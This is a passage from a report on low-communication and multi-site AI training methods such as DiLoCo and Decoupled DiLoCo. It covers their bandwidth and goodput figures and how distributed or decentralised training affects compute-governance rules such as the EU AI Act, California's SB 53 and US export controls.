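Averaging the sites' models would also keep them in sync, but the outer optimizer gives much better results. It has momentum, which means it takes earlier changes into account and moves the model further in directions that keep recurring.

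Each exchange moves about as much data as an ordinary gradient but happens only once every H batches, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. The next table applies this to Epoch AI's 10 GW design, where the gradient is 1.15 petabits and each batch takes 4.75 seconds to compute. It assumes the sites spread each transfer evenly over the time until the next one.

| Local steps (H) | Average traffic per link, each way | 800 Gbps channels needed |
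|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 Tbps | 304 |
| 24 | 10 Tbps | 13 |
| 100 | 2.4 Tbps | 4 |
| 500 | 0.5 Tbps | 1 |

The original design needed 7,500 channels per link because each exchange had to finish within 5% of the computing time. With 24 local steps and evenly spread traffic, 13 channels would be enough, and the cost of transceivers would fall to almost nothing.

In the original DiLoCo, the sites send everything at once and wait for the exchange to finish. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time in the background while training continues. This reduces peak traffic as well as average traffic.

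### Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo

Even in Streaming DiLoCo, the sites keep the same pace, so a failure at one can hold up the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) remove this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide the chips into groups called learners, and each trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the rest. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready. It combines their versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. One learner is enough for an update, but the syncer waits briefly for others if there is time.

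Douillard's accompanying blog post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports that the method needs 0.84 Gbps between eight data centers, while data parallelism needs 198 Gbps, about 236 times as much. Both bandwidths come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model that takes one second to compute each step and spends 95% of its time computing. Sending numbers with 4 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of about 4, since the method needs 3.3 Gbps without that compression. The remaining factor of 60 comes from exchanging each fragment of the model only once every 24 steps and giving the transfer two steps to finish in the background.

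The blog post also compares Decoupled DiLoCo's goodput of 88% with 27% for data parallelism, while the paper mainly compares it with 58%. All three numbers come from the same simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Data parallelism reaches 27% if every failure stops the whole system and 58% if the system is elastic, meaning it can continue with fewer chips. Google already used elasticity for Gemini 2.5, so 58% is the fairer baseline.

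Even that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit today, because the simulated chips fail more often than Meta's GPUs. Lee and colleagues report that Prometheus now runs for more than 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, against 8,760 chip-hours in the simulation. At Meta's rate, a million GPUs would have about as many interruptions as 160,000 simulated chips. With 150,000 chips, the simulation gives 88% for elastic data parallelism and 98% for eight learners. That ten-percentage-point gain would still be valuable, but it's much smaller than the blog post's chart suggests.

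The models performed about equally well. The blog post gives average scores on standard tests of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data parallelism. In the paper's experiments on a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the scores of the data-parallel runs alone varied by almost as much as this gap, depending on the simulated failures.

Douillard and colleagues also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with eight learners and links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran at about the same speed as with all learners in one data center. This result is more useful than their comparison with data parallelism, which was more than ten to twenty times slower over the same links. That gap is unsurprising, since a 16-bit gradient for this model takes at least 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat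 contrived" because anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more bandwidth.

According to a November 2026 item on the news aggregator Digg, the company Core Automation trained a 32-billion-parameter model over a still longer link, with clusters 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart connected at 25 Gbps. This evidence is second-hand. At that bandwidth, sending a full 16-bit gradient would take 20 seconds, while the distance would add less than a tenth of a second each way. Bandwidth would therefore be a much greater obstacle than distance, though exchanging data less often would reduce the bandwidth needed.

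### Would DiLoCo work for a frontier model?

These experiments alone don't show whether training across separate sites would work at the scale of the largest runs. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3e22 FLOP to train. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in October 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, or some 17,000 times as much. Google's tests used thousands of real chips, but its failure experiments simulated the million or more chips they covered.

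In relatively short training runs, Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism on text at both 5 and 9 billion parameters. On images, it trailed by 2.1 percentage points at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger. More data also helped. A 2-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than its data-parallel counterpart after 26 billion tokens but slightly better after 1.3 trillion. Both trends are encouraging because frontier models are larger and train on far more data, but a few small models are weak evidence that the trends continue to that scale.

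The number of sites and the time between exchanges are more worrying. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can beat data parallelism with a few workers, but its results get worse as workers or local steps increase if the amount of computation stays the same. In Google's own tests, the average image score of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 37.6% with 8 learners to 33.6% with 16, though text scores hardly changed. Douillard and colleagues expect the drop to be smaller with larger models and more data.

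*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) shows that on very slow links, keeping chips busy can make the model much worse. With eight workers connected at 100 Mbps, increasing the number of local steps from 100 to 1,000 raised the share of time spent computing from 36% to 85%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2. A company with its own fibre has no reason to use that many local steps, since 24 already remove most of the traffic.

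If each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design were a separate learner, there would be more learners than Google has tested. A developer could instead combine neighbouring sites into perhaps eight groups, with data parallelism inside each group and DiLoCo between groups. NVIDIA's test suggests that sites in a group could be as much as 1,000 km apart if their links were fast enough. Grouping sites would need more fibre than using DiLoCo alone, but it would keep the number of learners within the tested range.

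Developers may also avoid DiLoCo for practical reasons. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the training calculation unchanged, to avoid making work harder for the teams who tune and debug Meta's models. If a large run goes badly, engineers using a new training method have one more possible cause to investigate, so a company that can afford fast links may prefer to pay for them.

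### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Most of the difficulty so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts often takes most of the computation, and because each attempt is independent, distant sites can share this work without exchanging gradients.

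The sites that generate attempts send back mostly text and scores. If they produce 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each between two updates, at 4 bytes per token, they send 32 gigabits, which would take just over a second at 25 Gbps. An updated model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each is 16 terabits, which would take almost 11 minutes to send at 25 Gbps or 16 seconds at 1 Tbps. But the generating sites can keep using the old version while the new one arrives, whereas synchronous pretraining needs a gradient of that size for every batch.

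The model that generates attempts can only be so outdated, because its attempts become less representative of what the current model would do, and learning becomes less efficient or even unstable. The chips that update the model must still exchange gradients, which is easiest on one campus. Meta's goodput for Muse Wonder was over 90% in reinforcement learning and over 85% in pretraining. This is consistent with reinforcement learning being less tightly coupled, but both took place in New Albany, so they don't test the effect of distance.

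This division of labour would suit a network like Microsoft's. The Wisconsin site could update a model while the Atlanta site generated attempts for it. The run would draw power from both sites, and the links between them could be much slower than those synchronous pretraining needs. The larger the share of computation that goes into generating attempts, the less a developer needs to split pretraining between distant sites.

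## What does multi-site training change for compute governance?

A government that wants to regulate the most powerful AI models has to know who is training them. Compute governance finds this out by tracking the chips, data centers and large amounts of computation that training requires. Few companies can buy chips by the hundred thousand. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points out that the sites housing these chips use so much power and land that grid monitoring and satellite images can track them. A run spread over several sites needs at least as many chips, but each site is smaller and may fall under a different authority.

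### One organisation or many contributors

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) ask policymakers to separate two terms that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, contributors supply their own computers and no central body is in charge. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on machines on several continents.

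Distributed training will probably help the leading AI companies get past energy limits and stay ahead. That could make those companies more powerful, but it doesn't make them harder to identify. Decentralised training raises more difficult problems because it could put advanced models within reach of many more people, and if a model turned out to be dangerous, there might be nobody a government could order to stop. In a true peer-to-peer network, new machines join without anyone's approval and the rest keep running when some drop out.

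No training network had gone that far by 2025. A company organised INTELLECT-1, and a regulator could have held it responsible. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Owners of private data, such as conversations or car sensor records, could contribute to a model without handing the data over, and collectively owned models could offset the power of a few large companies. They take no position on whether decentralising AI would be good overall.

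Both papers warn that training across many small sites could make runs easier to hide from regulators. Even so, Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chips to stay relevant, because low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need.

### What each rule measures

Splitting a run matters legally only if a rule counts something that splitting changes. The table sorts the main rules by what they count.

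| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Status | Does splitting a run change what it catches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model's total training computation | 1e25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025 | No |
| California's SB 53 | A model's total training computation | 1e26 FLOP | In effect since January 2026 | No |
| US order of October 2023, training runs | A model's total training computation | 1e26 FLOP | Revoked January 2025 | No |
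| US order of October 2023, clusters | Peak speed of one data center | 1e20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 | Yes |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Computing power supplied to Chinese and certain other companies | 12 million units of processing performance | In effect since 19 November 2026 | Very little |

The EU and California laws, which Rahman still listed as current in May 2026, apply to a model wherever its developer trained it. The EU requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing. California requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. The training run in Epoch AI's 23-site design would use 5e28 FLOP, the same amount as it would on one campus. That is 5,000 times the EU's compute threshold and 500 times California's.

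Low-communication training could even push a model over a threshold sooner. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one copy of the model to eight was as harmful as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. A developer who wanted an equally good model would have to make up the difference with more computation. (Google's later tests with eight learners found almost no loss, so the true penalty may be smaller.)

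A weakness of these laws is that the total comes from the developer's own records. A government that doubts it can compare it with what it knows about the developer's data centers, but this is harder when there are many of them. Multi-site training therefore does not change the scope of such laws, but it makes them somewhat harder to enforce.

A rule that applies to single facilities can fail to cover computing capacity split between sites. The US executive order of October 2023 required reports on large computing clusters as well as on large training runs. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, connected by networking faster than 100 Gbps and capable of 1e20 operations per second. Two linked sites, each just below the computing threshold, would not have counted as a cluster, however closely they worked together.

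This gap would have mattered little for the largest runs. The 23 sites could perform a combined 2e22 operations per second, so even the smallest, with 3% of the power, would have had six times the threshold capacity. To keep every site below the threshold, a developer would have had to split the same 10 GW among about 200 data centers of 50 MW each. Even then, the training run itself would have been reportable, because the order had a separate threshold for total computation.

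The newest rule covers both chips and their users. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, closed a gap in its restrictions on China. Since 2009 it had held that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located in a third country even though it could not legally import them. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

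"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which draw 1.3 MW including cooling and other equipment. Meta used 21 times as many to train Llama 3.1.

The limit applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones, so spreading the chips over several sites doesn't avoid it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that data centers count as linked if their network lets them operate as one, pooling their resources, spreading work among themselves and keeping copies of the same data. Sites that exchange gradients after every batch seem to fit that description. It is less clear whether the definition covers separately owned computers that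 occasionally exchange updates over the internet. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the wording could still change, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the rule adds sites together.

Other governments could copy the change from the 2023 order to the 2026 rule. A facility rule can cover distributed training if it adds up the capacity of sites that work together, and a developer already needs a record of those connections to run the training. But the 2026 rule concerns foreign customers, so it would not apply to an American company that trained its own model at 23 American sites.

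### How visible would the sites be?

Multi-site training weakens any authority that controls only one place. If a state refused to let one of the 23 sites operate, the others could continue without it. An inspector at that site would also see only a small part of the run. The problem is worse across national borders, because a government has no right to inspect a data center in another country. Core Automation's reported test, with clusters 14,500 km apart, almost certainly involved two countries.

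The sites in Epoch AI's design would still be easy to find. Each would draw 300 to 800 MW, and the smallest would contain about 110,000 GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed, those GPUs could reach the EU's compute threshold in 15 hours and California's in less than a week. A government that monitored every data center above 100 MW would find all 23 sites. Since they belong to one company, a single order to its headquarters could stop the run.

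Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, made a similar case in March 2025 in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, which is mainly about what this report calls distributed training. They wrote that only around a dozen companies owned data centers with enough combined computing power to train a frontier model. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already collect data on how much computing power their customers use. They also argued that the sites would be too big to keep secret, and that connecting smaller ones would take large fibre projects, which are also easy to track.

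Low-communication training has since undermined the argument about fibre. It could cut the 10 GW design's needs from 7,500 channels per link to 13. One pair of fibres carries 64 such channels in Epoch AI's design, and Kryś and colleagues note that vast amounts of installed fibre across the United States lie unused. A developer might therefore be able to lease its links instead of laying new fibre. Nobody has shown that these methods work for a frontier model, but a regulator shouldn't rely on fibre construction to reveal a network.

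The rest of the argument has held up better. Exchanging data less often doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, the electricity they use or the money needed to buy them, and these requirements keep the number of frontier developers small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites Mueller's stronger objection that AI computation is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing infrastructure.

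Mueller's objection is more convincing for modest runs than for the largest ones. With the hardware in the 10 GW design, a 100-day run needs only 20 MW to reach California's threshold and 2 MW to reach the EU's. A run of either size could take place in a single data center without standing out. For models near the legal thresholds, better chips have done more to make training hard to detect than spreading it across sites has. A frontier run of several gigawatts would have to be split across hundreds of sites to be as hard to detect, and someone would still have to buy millions of chips.

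Reinforcement learning could change this, as Transformer also warned, because the machines that generate attempts at tasks can be small and far apart. INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025, involved more than 800 nodes, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. A threshold on total training computation would cover most of that computation only if it counted generating attempts as training. However, INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an already pretrained model, so this kind of run still depends on someone having done the pretraining, which is harder to distribute. INTELLECT-2's developer, Prime Intellect, also trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on centralised hardware.

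### Training over the public internet

Decentralised training relies on much slower connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take 5,000 years if contributors exchanged full gradients after every batch. INTELLECT-1 reduced communication by using DiLoCo with 100 local steps between exchanges and 8-bit updates. Its contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results.

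Epoch AI thinks that combining such techniques would make much larger runs technically feasible, although the models would be somewhat worse. If the penalty seen with eight copies kept growing at the same rate, a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a centralised one.

The largest decentralised pretraining runs counted in December 2025 used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Covenant AI has since released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Rahman reports that its machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections delayed training very little. If the developers followed the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the run took about 6e23 FLOP, at the top of the earlier range.

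Decentralised training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would match frontier training in about five and a half years, or around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, because the organisers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips.

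Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to judge how much computing power decentralized training could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, reached 2.4e18 operations per second at its peak, enough for about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that training is a very different kind of work, so the usable figure would be lower. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center and allow a training run of 3e27 FLOP. That is larger than the training run of any 2025 model, but Epoch AI's older trend implies a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030, nearly 70 times larger still. Bitcoin also pays the people who run its machines. According to Kryś and colleagues, the main decentralized training startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, half a percent of the value of Bitcoin's equipment.

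The forecast is reassuring about the frontier, but legal thresholds don't rise as the frontier advances, so decentralised runs could produce models that the law covers years before they produce the best models in the world. If they grow 20-fold a year from 6e23 FLOP, they would pass the EU's threshold of 1e25 around the end of 2026 and California's 1e26 in the second half of 2027. Whether the law would work then depends on whether an identifiable company still organises the run. Epoch AI also concludes that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate by watching large data centers. That method would not cover models that a volunteer network could train.

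### Power shortages as a brake on AI

Multi-site training also affects forecasts of how long governments have to prepare for AI progress. Epoch AI expects securing power to remain a major challenge, but it thinks utilities that can't or won't serve multi-gigawatt sites are unlikely to slow AI scaling much, because a developer can go to several utilities instead. If so, governments won't gain much time to prepare when no single utility can supply the next giant campus. For the same reason, a local moratorium would probably move part of a run elsewhere without making it smaller.

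Spreading a training run across sites can get around local power limits but not a national shortage, because it doesn't add to the electricity supply. Forecasters should therefore look at the total power and chips that one company can combine. The largest single campus is the easiest for outside observers to measure, but its capacity may understate the largest run possible for a company like Microsoft, which has linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.
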